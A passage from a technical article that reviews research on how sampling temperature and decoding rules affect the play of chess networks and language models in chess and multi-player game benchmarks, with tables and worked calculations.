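where p(g) is the probability of strategy g. D is the chance that two independent draws would name different strategies. If the player gives one strategy 0.7 and another 0.3, D is 0.42. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. As evidence accumulates, the draws nearly always agree and the cost of sampling disappears. Kang concludes that, with probability 1, play eventually comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

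The proof assumes that each player's list of strategies is finite and includes the one the opponent is really using. Including it is hard when the opponent is also a language model, because its behaviour may not match any strategy that somebody wrote down in advance. The proof also assumes that observed play eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response, and that all players follow the rule and carry out the plan it selects. In Kang's experiments, the model only named a strategy from a fixed list, and a program then simulated the possible replies and chose the best one.

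The theorem doesn't recommend any particular temperature. If the model names the opponent's strategy in a single token, with probabilities that match its beliefs, any fixed temperature leads to the same guess once the evidence overwhelmingly favours one strategy. Kang also proves that if all players respond to their opponent's single most likely next move, with no randomness, and their predictions become accurate, they eventually reach an equilibrium of the one-round game. Convergence therefore doesn't require sampling, and the argument shows only that sampling need not prevent it. Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good payoff, since mutual betrayal is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

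Kang also has to exclude the games in which randomness matters most. The theorem leaves out any game in which every player gets less by committing to one move and letting the opponents respond than by responding well to the opponents, even when the opponents try to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. In the matching-pennies table, either player receives $10 by committing to one move but at least $15 by responding well, so the game falls outside the theorem, as does rock-paper-scissors.

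## Chess models matched at different temperatures

Chess gives two separate measures of decision quality. A chess engine such as Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, can estimate how much each move changes the player's chance of winning. The results of whole games give a rating. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

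E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64 percent, and a 400-point lead to 91 percent. Perfect play in chess never needs randomness, because both players see the whole board and move in turn. Lowering the temperature should therefore help any model that tends to give better moves higher probability.

Researchers have run these experiments on very different systems. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero uses neural networks that are not language models. They read a position and output a probability for each legal move, so temperature acts directly on the distribution over moves. Other experiments use small language models trained or fine-tuned on chess moves. These models write each move token by token and can write an illegal one. For general language models such as OpenAI's o3, chess was a small part of training, and many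 of them reason at length before they move. The Leela results show the effect of spreading play over good and bad legal moves, which should carry over to any player. They don't cover illegal output, alternative spellings of a move or sampled reasoning.

### Greedy and sampled play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran a round-robin tournament between sixteen versions of one Leela network twice, once with greedy play and once with sampling at T = 1. One version was the full network, and each of the others chose its moves from the signal at an earlier stage of the network's 15 layers. A Leela network normally guides a search through future moves, but here it played without search.

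Two greedy players repeat the same game whenever they start from the same position, so each pair played from 200 standard openings. They played each opening once per side under greedy decoding (400 games per pair) and five times per side when sampling (2,000 games per pair).

| Version of the network | Rating, greedy | Rating, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 2268 | 1367 |
| One layer short | 1670 | 1119 |
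| Two layers short | 1356 | 1065 |
| Input only | 351 | 46 |

The 901-point gap between the full network's two ratings doesn't measure how much strength it loses by sampling. A rating places a player relative to the others in the same pool, and adding 500 points to everyone's rating would fit the results equally well. Sandmann and colleagues fixed the greedy scale with an outside network rated at 2292, but that network has no rating in the sampled tournament, so nothing ties the two scales together. A single player's ratings can also differ widely between pools. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, mention a chess network rated 2895 against humans on the website Lichess and 2299 in a tournament of engines.

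Differences within one pool are easier to interpret. Under greedy play, the full network leads the version with one fewer layer by 598 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 97 percent. Under sampling, the lead is 248 points, for an expected score of 81 percent. When both sides sometimes play a bad move by chance, the stronger player wins less reliably.

Sandmann and colleagues also put the networks on Lichess. To vary the games without fixed openings, they had the networks sample at T = 1 for the first five moves. Several moves are usually sound in the opening, so randomness should weaken play less there than later in the game.

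Miłosz and colleagues measured how much sampling weakens play by entering the same Leela network twice in a single pool. One copy sampled at T = 1 throughout. The other set its temperature to the entropy of the network's win, draw or loss forecast, which is 0 when the forecast puts all the probability on one result and about 1.1 when all three are equally likely. This second copy rated 361 points higher, with a margin of 29, which predicts a score of about 89 percent against the first. The two copies had identical weights, so the whole difference came from decoding. Neither copy was fully greedy, so the figure does not measure the gap between greedy play and sampling.

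### Sampled strength and concentration

Miłosz and colleagues had fine-tuned the other eight players in that tournament from the same base network by self-play. Every player sampled its moves, and the fine-tuned networks rated between 357 and 671 points above the base at T = 1. In a separate greedy tournament, where networks always played their top move, the best version of each fine-tuned network rated within 17 points of the base. Fine-tuning had barely changed the strength of the networks' top moves, but it had made the networks play those moves much more often.

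The researchers measured this concentration by the entropy of each player's move probabilities. The base at T = 1 had an average entropy of 1.69, about the same as an even choice among five moves. The top-rated player's was 0.06, so it nearly always played the same move in a given position. Miłosz and colleagues conclude that sampled ratings mainly reflect how concentrated a player's probabilities are, and they use greedy ratings to measure skill.

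Players with lower entropy generally rated higher. The four with the lowest entropy took the first four places in order, and the one with the highest came last. The pattern was weaker in the middle of the table, where one network with an entropy of 1.52 rated 585 and another with an entropy of 0.74 rated 476. Entropy doesn't measure how bad a player's less likely moves are.

The choice of decoding rule can reverse a ranking. Miłosz and colleagues trained one network with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied play. Its rating was 119 points below the base network's when both played greedily, but 357 points above it when both sampled at T = 1. Similarly, on any benchmark that samples all its models at one temperature, a model could rank higher because training had sharpened its probabilities, even if its most probable moves had not improved.

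### Where sampling loses games

Miłosz and colleagues describe an endgame in which only one of 24 legal moves is checkmate. The base network gives the mate a probability of 68.7 percent and a harmless check 26.6 percent, so at T = 1 it misses the mate nearly one time in three. Halving the temperature would raise the chance of mate to about 87 percent. A top-p of 0.9 would raise it only to 72 percent, because the mate's probability is below 0.9, so the sampler also keeps the check. Under the forecast-based rule, the temperature fell to 0.008 and the network mated every time. In a balanced opening position, the same rule gave a temperature of 0.89 and left the probabilities almost unchanged.

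Errors add up when several moves in a row have to be right. On 20,000 of the hardest Lichess puzzles, the base network solved 60 percent under greedy decoding. Miłosz and colleagues calculated that at T = 1 it would sample the whole solution with an average probability of 30 percent.

Greedy decoding also makes mistakes, because the most probable move is sometimes wrong. In a larger set of puzzles, the base network's top move was wrong in 6,840 of 231,739 positions, or about 3 percent. In 71 percent of those cases, the right move ranked second, so sampling would sometimes find it, but greedy decoding never would.

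Sandmann and colleagues traced many such errors in a smaller Leela network. They found thousands of puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output replaced it, usually with a quiet move. Sacrifices were involved in 87 percent of these puzzles. Training had given the model a bias toward safe play, which helps in most positions but hurts in these. They recovered 72 percent of the lost solutions by steering the network's internal signals away from safe play. Raising the temperature would be a much cruder remedy, because it would add the same randomness to the 97 percent of puzzle positions where the top move is already right.

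Weaker players show a similar pattern. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested their theorem that low temperature works as a vote among the players a model imitates. They trained small, 50-million-parameter language models on Lichess games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model read only the written record of the game, so it had to track the board itself. It played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

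At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, well above anyone they had imitated. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because stronger players make more similar choices, which leaves fewer differing errors for a vote to cancel. Moves in common positions were less varied in the games with higher rating limits, which agrees with their explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

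To find out where the improvement came from, they took 100 games that the weakest model had played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish's lowest level. For each move in those games, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and another 100 at 0.75, and had Stockfish evaluate them.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
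| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 produced an average gain of about two percentage points per move, but the gain exceeded five points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low temperature helps a lot in a few positions, rather than a little in all of them. This would be expected if most positions offer several moves of similar value and only a few offer a tempting blunder. Even at 0.001, the model found Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time. The lower temperature removed some random errors, but not those where the model gave a bad move the highest probability.

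### Illegal moves under top-k and top-p

Unlike Leela's networks, a model that writes its moves as text can play illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested how easily an opponent can provoke them. They trained 24 small models with the GPT-2 architecture on chess games alone. Each model wrote a move as its starting and destination squares, with a third token for pawn promotions.

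The opponent always played legal moves, and it won as soon as the model produced an illegal one. Games started from 1,000 openings of ten moves. Some versions of the opponent moved at random, some played the move the model considered least likely, and the most aggressive looked for positions where the model was likely to reply with an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity tested the models with greedy decoding, top-k with k = 4 and top-p with p = 0.9. The table gives the opponent's success rate against three of the models.

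| Model's training games | Opponent's method | Greedy | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million engine games | Random legal moves | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| 16 million human games | Random legal moves | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 million random games | Moves the model finds least likely | 52% | 94% | 97% |
| 10 million random games | Moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply | 97% | 96% | 98% |

Both forms of sampling made the models easier to defeat in most of the tests. The exceptions were small and mostly occurred where the opponent already succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Besides illegal moves, the success rates include wins where the model declared an unfinished game over. In the researchers' breakdown of causes, these false endings made up about half of the successes in the last row but less than a tenth in the first.

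Top-p failed to prevent these errors because an illegal square can be among the most probable tokens when a model tracks the board incorrectly. Top-k with k = 4 also keeps four destination squares even if the chosen piece can legally reach only one. The experiment shows that truncated sampling was less reliable than greedy decoding, even with settings that remove most of the tail. It did not test sampling from the full distribution, which could have been worse than top-p or top-k.

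The models trained on the larger datasets made legal moves at least 99.7 percent of the time in unseen games of the kind they had learned from. The failures appeared when an opponent, even one moving at random, led the models into unfamiliar positions. A model's rate of legal moves in normal games is therefore a poor guide to how much sampling randomness it can tolerate in unusual ones.

### What a legality filter changes

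Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, found that a higher temperature helped. Fauber fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small general language model, on a million chess positions with the moves that players had chosen, and tested it on 1,000 problems in which White can give check or checkmate in one move. A program checked each answer against the rules and, if the move was illegal, had the model generate another, up to 100 times.

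In the sampled runs, which all allowed 100 attempts, performance improved as the temperature rose from 1 to 3.5 and then levelled off. At 3.5, more than 99 percent of the answers were legal and 24 percent were legal moves that gave check or mate, compared with about 60 percent and 12 percent for a single greedy attempt. Because the greedy run differed in both temperature and number of attempts, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

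The filter explains why. Suppose that the legal moves have a total probability of L on each draw. The chance of drawing at least one legal move in n attempts is

1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

and the program plays the first one it draws. A greedy model whose favourite move is illegal would repeat that move 100 times. A slightly warmer one might do little better. Suppose that a model gives 95 percent to an illegal move, 3 percent to a checkmate and 2 percent to a harmless legal move, each a single token.

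| Setting | Legal move on one draw | Legal move within 100 draws | Program plays the mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.1% | 13% | 9% |
| T = 1 | 5% | 99% | 60% |
| T = 2 | 24% | 100% | 55% |

Raising the temperature at first makes the model more likely to play a legal move instead of the illegal one. Once a legal move is almost certain, raising it further only brings the probabilities of the mate and the harmless move closer together. The best temperature is higher when the model assigns a higher probability to the illegal move, which may be why Fauber's results kept improving up to a temperature of 3.5.

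Without a filter to discard illegal moves, a temperature of 3.5 would probably ruin this model's play. If each draw has just a 4.5 percent chance of being legal, 100 attempts will produce at least one legal move 99 percent of the time, so the program can discard many illegal ones. Zhang and colleagues allowed far fewer attempts, and a model lost the game after five illegal ones. Near a temperature of zero those five attempts were almost identical, so the rule should have favoured higher temperatures, but low temperatures still produced the best ratings.

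A program that knows the rules can also compute the probability of every legal move and play the most probable one, which in the example above is always the mate. Leela's networks assign probabilities only to legal moves, and sampling made the base network weaker. Fauber's result therefore supports high temperature as a way to escape illegal moves when the program can only ask the model for another move, but it is weak evidence that randomness improves the choice among legal moves. The test also counted any check as a success, although many checks are bad moves, and it did not measure strength over whole games.

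### General language models

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) tested more than 50 general language models on full games. The default settings were a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 1, which excludes no tokens. The exceptions were OpenAI's reasoning models, which did not accept a temperature setting, and DeepSeek-R1, which used its recommended temperature of 0.6 where possible. Three groups of ablations, which are tests that change one part of the set-up at a time, varied the actions available to the model, the board format and the information in the prompt. None varied temperature or top-p, so the results cannot show how decoding affected play.

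On each turn, a model could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid answers in a row or used ten steps without moving. Against an opponent that moved at random, such failures ended 72 percent of the games played by models without special training in reasoning, and 24 percent of those played by reasoning models. A low temperature was not enough to keep these models within the rules. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail much less often.

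The quality of the legal moves also varied widely. Kolasani and colleagues called a move a blunder if, by Stockfish's evaluation, it lowered the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason before answering, blundered on 31 percent of its moves, while the reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 4 percent at medium effort. A temperature of 0.3 strongly favours the more probable tokens, so most of GPT-4.1-mini's blunders were probably moves to which it assigned the highest probability, and greedy decoding would have repeated them.

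Some models relied more than others on being able to request a list of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues removed this option and compared the results with games that kept it and used the same board format. Against the random player, Grok 3 Mini at low effort fell from 63 to 37 percent of the points, and o4-mini at low effort fell from 95 to 87 percent. Fauber's program replaced illegal answers with newly sampled ones, while the list only gave the model information that it could still misread or ignore.

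## Temperature sweeps in game benchmarks for language models

The chess benchmark for general language models kept the temperature fixed, but other researchers have run temperature sweeps, in which a model plays the same games at several temperatures. Two of the best documented sweeps, both from 2024, used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. Newer models play far better, so these results are useful mainly for what they show about the effect of temperature. The two sweeps seem at first to contradict each other, because a higher temperature made GPT-3.5 lose more board games in one but raised its overall score in the other.

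### Games against a cooler copy

*GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of ten two-player games. Four are deterministic, with no dice, cards or hidden information: Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Nim and Breakthrough (a race to the far side of a board). The benchmark groups the other six as probabilistic: Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, the dice game Pig, a sealed-bid auction, a negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

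In the sweep, a model at a temperature of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 played against the same model at 0.2, the benchmark's standard setting. Both players had the same weights, so any consistent advantage must come from the temperature. The prompt required an answer without explanation, so the temperature acted almost directly on the tokens that named the move.

The score is the normalized relative advantage, or NRA:

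NRA = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ + S₂)

Here S₁ is the player's total score over all matches and S₂ is the opponent's. In a game with a winner and a loser, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The NRA ranges from −1, when the player loses every match, to 1, and is 0 when the two total scores are equal. The table gives the NRA of the player with the higher temperature.

| Model | Temperature | Probabilistic games | Deterministic games |
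|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.4 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

In the deterministic games, the player with the higher temperature did worse in all six comparisons, and its results declined as the temperature rose. An NRA of −0.10 means that GPT-3.5 took 45 percent of the points, and −0.34 means that it took 33 percent, a deficit of about 120 Elo points. Raising its temperature to 0.8 apparently hurt GPT-3.5 more than facing a stronger model did, since GPT-4 had an NRA of only 0.09 against it in the same four games when both played at 0.2.

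Each experiment consisted of only 20 matches. In a single game, the NRA over 20 matches without draws has a standard error of about 0.22, so a player would have to lose at least 15 of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The figures in the table average over several games, probably with 20 matches in each, because an NRA over 20 matches in total would have to be a multiple of 0.05, and −0.34 is not. In 80 matches, 27 more losses than wins would give −0.3375, which rounds to −0.34.

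With 80 independent matches, the standard error is about 0.11. GPT-3.5's result at 0.8 is three standard errors below zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Its results at 0.4 and 0.6 are only about one standard error below zero. The five deterministic results other than −0.34 average −0.08, with a standard error of 0.05, which suggests but does not establish a small disadvantage.

The matches may not be independent, however. All the variety in the deterministic games comes from sampling, so at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.4 two copies of a model may repeatedly play much the same game. The Leela tournaments in the previous section avoided this problem by starting from 200 different openings. Duan and colleagues also counted only matches in which both players made legal moves throughout, so the NRA would not reflect any increase in illegal moves at higher temperatures.

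The probabilistic games show no consistent pattern. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than its cooler copy at all three temperatures, and CodeLlama did worse by about the same amount at each. Duan and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model. Luck with the cards or dice makes these results noisier, and the NRA is a poor measure for some of the games. In negotiation, it doesn't capture any effect of temperature on the players' combined earnings, because two players who earn 8 points each have an NRA of zero, and so do two who earn 2 points each. In Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, the opponent was a copy of the same model with no record of earlier matches, so it could not learn to exploit predictable play.

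### Ten copies in one game

In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the sweep whose results seem to favour high temperatures. Their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, puts ten copies of one model into each of eight group games and scores their behaviour from 0 to 100. Six of the games last 20 rounds, and the players learn the results after each round. By default, the model answers without written reasoning.

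Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a set of games at six temperatures. Its overall score was 38.1 at T = 0 and 45.9 at T = 1, with scores of 36.7, 41.9, 39.9 and 43.2 at the four temperatures in between. They apparently ran the games once at each temperature except T = 1, where they ran them five times. Those five runs scored between 41.7 and 47.1, with an average of 44.4, so the score at T = 0 is lower than any of them. They still describe the model as robust to temperature, because its scores in most individual games changed little.

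They repeated the sweep with three stronger models. The next table shows the average score of the five runs at T = 1 minus the single score at T = 0, so a positive number means the score was higher with sampling.

| Game | What earns a score of 100 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-3.1-70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 2/3 of the average | Everyone picks 0 | +15.4 | +8.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
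| El Farol Bar | Exactly six of the ten go | +12.9 | +53.0 | −0.3 | +3.3 |
| Divide the Dollar | Bids add up to exactly 100 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −4.8 |
| Public goods | Nobody contributes | +23.6 | +56.8 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Diner's dilemma | Everyone orders the costly dish | +2.8 | +20.1 | +2.4 | −16.3 |
| Sealed-bid auction | Everyone bids 0 | −0.1 | +3.2 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| Battle Royale | Everyone aims at the best shot | 0.0 | −16.7 | −7.6 | −6.4 |
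| Pirate game | Every proposal and vote is optimal | −3.4 | +18.0 | −8.1 | −15.1 |
| Overall | | +6.3 | +16.9 | −2.4 | −5.0 |

Sampling raised the overall scores of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA and slightly lowered those of Gemini and GPT-4o, the two models that scored highest at T = 0. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain came from the guessing, bar and public goods games, where the scoring rule can reward randomness that benefits the players little or not at all.

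**El Farol Bar.** Each player decides whether to go to a bar or stay home. Going pays 10 if at most six of the ten go and nothing if more do, while staying home pays 5. The score measures how far the share of players who go is from 60 percent in each round:

score = 100 × (0.6 − average distance from 0.6) / 0.6

Ten players who all make the same choice every time score 33 if they go and 0 if they stay home. Ten players who each toss a fair coin score about 75 on average, without understanding the game.

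LLaMA scored 6.7 at T = 0. Ten copies that always made the same choice would get that score if they all went in four rounds and all stayed home in the other sixteen. LLaMA scored 50.0 at T = 0.2 and averaged 59.7 over the five runs at T = 1. Randomness helps in this game because it lets identical players make different choices, but the score exaggerates how much they gain. Players who each go with a probability of 60 percent, which the benchmark treats as optimal, score about 80 and earn 5.1 each per round, while players who all stay home score 0 and earn 5. Players who each go with a probability of 50 percent score lower than those who go 60 percent of the time but earn more, about 6.2 each.

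GPT-3.5 went to the bar about half the time regardless of the bar's capacity, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it was acting randomly. Its average score of 68.7 at T = 1 is a little below the score expected from deciding by fair coin flips.

In "Guess 2/3 of the average", each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0. The score is 100 minus the average choice. GPT-3.5 scored 48.0 at T = 0 and averaged 63.4 at T = 1, so its average choice was 52 at T = 0 and about 37 at T = 1.

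The rules may explain why greedy copies stayed near 50. If all ten pick 50, the target is 33 and they are all equally close to it, so the program tells them all they won and none has a reason to change. When the copies sample, their choices differ and the lower numbers usually win, which gives the others a reason to go lower in the next round. Huang and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the previous round's result, which fits this explanation. The higher score reflects a move towards equilibrium, but the players do not win more often, since they already win every round when they all pick 50.

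In the public goods game, each player has 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. The pot doubles, and the ten players split it equally. A player gets back only 0.2 tokens for each token contributed, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. The score is therefore the percentage of tokens that players keep. Yet if players contribute c tokens on average, they end the round with an average of 20 + c.

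LLaMA kept about a third of its tokens at T = 0 and 91 percent at T = 1. Its score rose from 33.8 to 90.6, while its average earnings fell from 33.2 tokens per round to 21.9. GPT-3.5's score rose from 15.3 to 38.9, and its earnings fell from 36.9 tokens to 32.2. Sampling therefore improved these decisions as measured by closeness to the selfish equilibrium, but reduced the payoff to a group of copies that all play the same way.

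Some of GPT-3.5's higher score could be noise, since a player who contributes a random number of tokens scores 50, but noise alone can't explain LLaMA's 90.6. One possible reason is that identical players all contribute the same amount, so they never see a free rider profit. Once sampling makes contributions differ, players can see from the published results that those who gave less ended up with more.

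The diner's dilemma has the same structure. Ten players split a restaurant bill, and each gains by ordering the costly dish because the others pay most of the difference in price. Each player's payoff is 0 if everyone orders the costly dish and 5 if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-3.5 ordered the cheap dish every time at every temperature from 0 to 0.8 and scored 0, although that choice gave the group its highest payoff.

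The auction score has a different flaw, in that it rewards low bids even when they lose. It is the percentage by which players bid below what the item is worth to them (their valuation), so a player who always bids zero scores 100 despite almost never winning. In equilibrium, ten bidders whose valuations are drawn uniformly from the same range each bid 90 percent of their valuation, which scores only 10. Bids could not exceed the valuation, so random errors by a player who bids close to it would mostly lower the bid and raise the score. In practice, temperature made little difference to GPT-3.5's auction score.

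The remaining three games reward one right action, and their scores mostly fell with sampling. In Divide the Dollar, players get their bids only if the total does not exceed 100, so each should bid 10. GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 at T = 0 and between 94.0 and 95.7 in the five runs at T = 1. All four models scored lower with sampling, though the change was negligible for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. In Battle Royale, players take turns shooting at each other, and the score is the share of turns on which they aim at the most accurate opponent. In the pirate game, players propose and vote on ways to divide 100 coins. Six of the eight scores in these two games were lower at T = 1 and one did not change. LLaMA's score in the pirate game rose, with its five runs at T = 1 ranging from 42.8 to 81.8.

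Scores vary so much between runs that a single run at each temperature can easily mislead. GPT-4o's five runs of the bar game at T = 1 scored between 41.7 and 95.0, and the temperature sweep happened to use the highest. The sweep's scores were 66.7 at T = 0, 44.2 at T = 0.4 and 95.0 at T = 1, which makes the effect of temperature look strong.

In some games, changing the prompt affected scores more than changing the temperature. GPT-3.5's score in the diner's dilemma varied between 0 and 57 across five wordings of the game, and rose to 82.5 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Step-by-step reasoning raised its overall score by 12 points, more than any change of temperature did.

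### Every decision in small hidden-information games

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) looked at individual decisions instead of final scores. It tested three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo) on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, the card game Goofspiel and the board game Dark Hex. In each game, the models played 10,000 hands against each of four fixed opponents. A near-equilibrium strategy, computed by a solver for each game, served as the reference for each decision. The researchers ran everything at T = 0 and, after seeing the results, repeated it at T = 0.2.

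Kuhn poker has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player receives one and can bet or pass. A King always wins when the players compare cards and a Jack always loses, so a player should take the card into account. Kingston and colleagues call a model's decision state-blind if it does not depend on such differences. To measure this, they group each model's decisions by seat and legal actions. If the model takes the same action in every situation in a group, such as betting whether it holds a Jack, a Queen or a King, all the decisions in that group count as state-blind. The model's state-blind share is the proportion of all its decisions that are state-blind.

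They also asked each model, in a separate call, for the probability of each possible hidden state of the opponent. They measured the error in these stated beliefs as half the sum of the absolute differences from the correct probabilities against an equilibrium opponent. If the correct probabilities are 50 and 50 percent and the model gives 70 and 30, the error is 0.2. They then measured how often the model's action was a best response to its stated beliefs.

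| Measure | T = 0 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief error, Qwen | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| Belief error, OLMo | 0.283 | 0.298 |
| Belief error, Mistral | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| Action fits stated belief, Qwen | 0.528 | 0.535 |
| Action fits stated belief, OLMo | 0.390 | 0.434 |
| Action fits stated belief, Mistral | 0.431 | 0.402 |
| State-blind share, OLMo in Kuhn poker | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| State-blind share, OLMo in Leduc poker | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

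The belief measures barely changed, but OLMo's state-blind share in Kuhn poker fell from 1.00 at T = 0, where the model made the same choice with every card, to 0.00. Among the combinations of model, game and opponent that the researchers could assess, the number with a share of 1 fell from 16 out of 46 to 5 out of 50.

OLMo's choices may still not have depended on its cards at 0.2. A group counts as state-blind only if every decision in it is the same action, so a single different action removes the whole group from the count. Suppose a model bets with 80 percent probability at T = 1, whatever card it holds. Its odds of betting are 4 to 1, and at T = 0.2 they become 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. Over 5,000 decisions, the model has a 99 percent chance of passing at least once. Its state-blind share would then fall from 1 to 0, even though its card still had no effect on its choices.

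The belief measures are averages, so one unusual action in a thousand hardly affects them. This difference between the measures could explain much of the contrast in the table. Kingston and colleagues attribute part of the state-blind pattern to greedy decoding and advise checking such results at a second temperature before treating them as a property of a model.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the temperature. With an earlier version of the prompt, also at T = 0, OLMo's share in Kuhn poker was between 0.00 and 0.37, while Mistral's was 1.00. With the later version, OLMo's share was higher than Mistral's.

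A model with a high state-blind share can also still make good decisions by the solver's standard. At T = 0, 83 percent of OLMo's choices in Kuhn poker were within 0.01 payoff units of the best available choice, compared with 78 percent for Qwen, whose state-blind share was 0.00. The solver values each action as if both players followed the equilibrium strategy from then on, and under that assumption many choices in Kuhn poker are equally good. This measure does not include the gains an opponent could make by noticing that OLMo's bets carried no information about its card.

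### Depth of reasoning in one-shot games

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that temperature made little difference. They tested six models, three of them reasoning models, on three games from behavioural economics at a baseline temperature of 0.5, then repeated the tests at 0.25 and 0.75.

One of the games was guessing two-thirds of the average with 11 players, which economists call a beauty contest. Kader and Lee asked each model for 100 separate answers and estimated how many steps of reasoning lay behind them. A player who doesn't think about the others picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A player who expects this picks 33, and one who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. A player who reasons k steps, called a level-k player, picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates what share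 of the answers belongs to each level and treats small departures from these numbers as random error.

This method misses some effects of temperature. If sampling turns an answer of 22 into 21 or 23, the change counts as error in the fitted model and the estimated level stays the same. The estimate would change only if temperature moved answers from one level to another. If a model were twice as likely to pick 22 as 33 at a temperature of 1, the share of answers at 22 would be 94 percent at a temperature of 0.25 and 72 percent at 0.75. A hundred answers per setting should be enough to detect a change that large. The small effect therefore suggests that each model either gave one level a much higher probability than the others or, if it reasoned first, reached the same level regardless of which words it sampled.

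In GAMA-Bench, by contrast, GPT-3.5 chose lower numbers in the same game as the temperature rose. The main difference is probably feedback. GAMA-Bench's players saw the result of each of 20 rounds, while the beauty-contest models answered only once. GPT-3.5 started close to 50 and chose lower numbers in later rounds. The model matters too, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed in GAMA-Bench's version either. Both already picked numbers close to 5 on average, which left little room for improvement.

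### Why the sweeps disagree

| Sweep | Models | Temperatures | Sample per setting | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-34B | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 against 0.2 | 20 matches, probably in each game | Worse in deterministic games, mixed in the others |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, LLaMA-3.1-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 | One run, but five at T = 1 | Higher scores for two models, slightly lower for two |
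| Kingston and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Mistral Nemo | 0 and 0.2 | 10,000 hands per opponent | Beliefs steady, far fewer state-blind decisions |
| Kader and Lee | Six, including three reasoning models | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 100 answers per game | Little effect |

Small samples explain some of the disagreement, such as GPT-4o's swings in the bar game, but not the largest effects. LLaMA scored 6.7 in the bar game at T = 0, while the worst of its five runs at T = 1 scored 55.8. OLMo's change in Kuhn poker was measured over thousands of hands against each opponent.

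The effect of temperature depends more on the type of game. Higher temperature usually lowered scores where one action was clearly right, as in chess, GTBench's deterministic games and Divide the Dollar. It helped in the bar game, which, like the coordination experiment described earlier, requires identical players to make different choices.

The public goods game doesn't fit this division. It has one selfish best action in every round, yet sampling raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA. These two models preferred the wrong action by the benchmark's standard, and the covariance formula from the theory section predicts that lowering the temperature makes play worse in that case. Gemini contributed nothing at any temperature, so temperature didn't affect its score.

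The choice of score can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same moves. In the public goods game, LLaMA scored higher at T = 1 but earned about a third less. The state-blind share can fall sharply after a few unusual actions, and the beauty-contest estimates treat small random changes as error. A sweep that reported payoffs alongside these scores would be much easier to interpret.

The studies also tested different temperature ranges. Some of the largest changes came between 0 and 0.2, where LLaMA's score rose from 6.7 to 50.0 in the bar game and from 33.8 to 79.8 in public goods, and OLMo's play in Kuhn poker began to depend on the game state. GTBench's lowest setting was 0.2 and the beauty-contest study's was 0.25, so neither could detect a change between 0 and 0.2. A finding that temperature hardly matters between 0.25 and 0.75 doesn't show that greedy decoding is equivalent to sampling.

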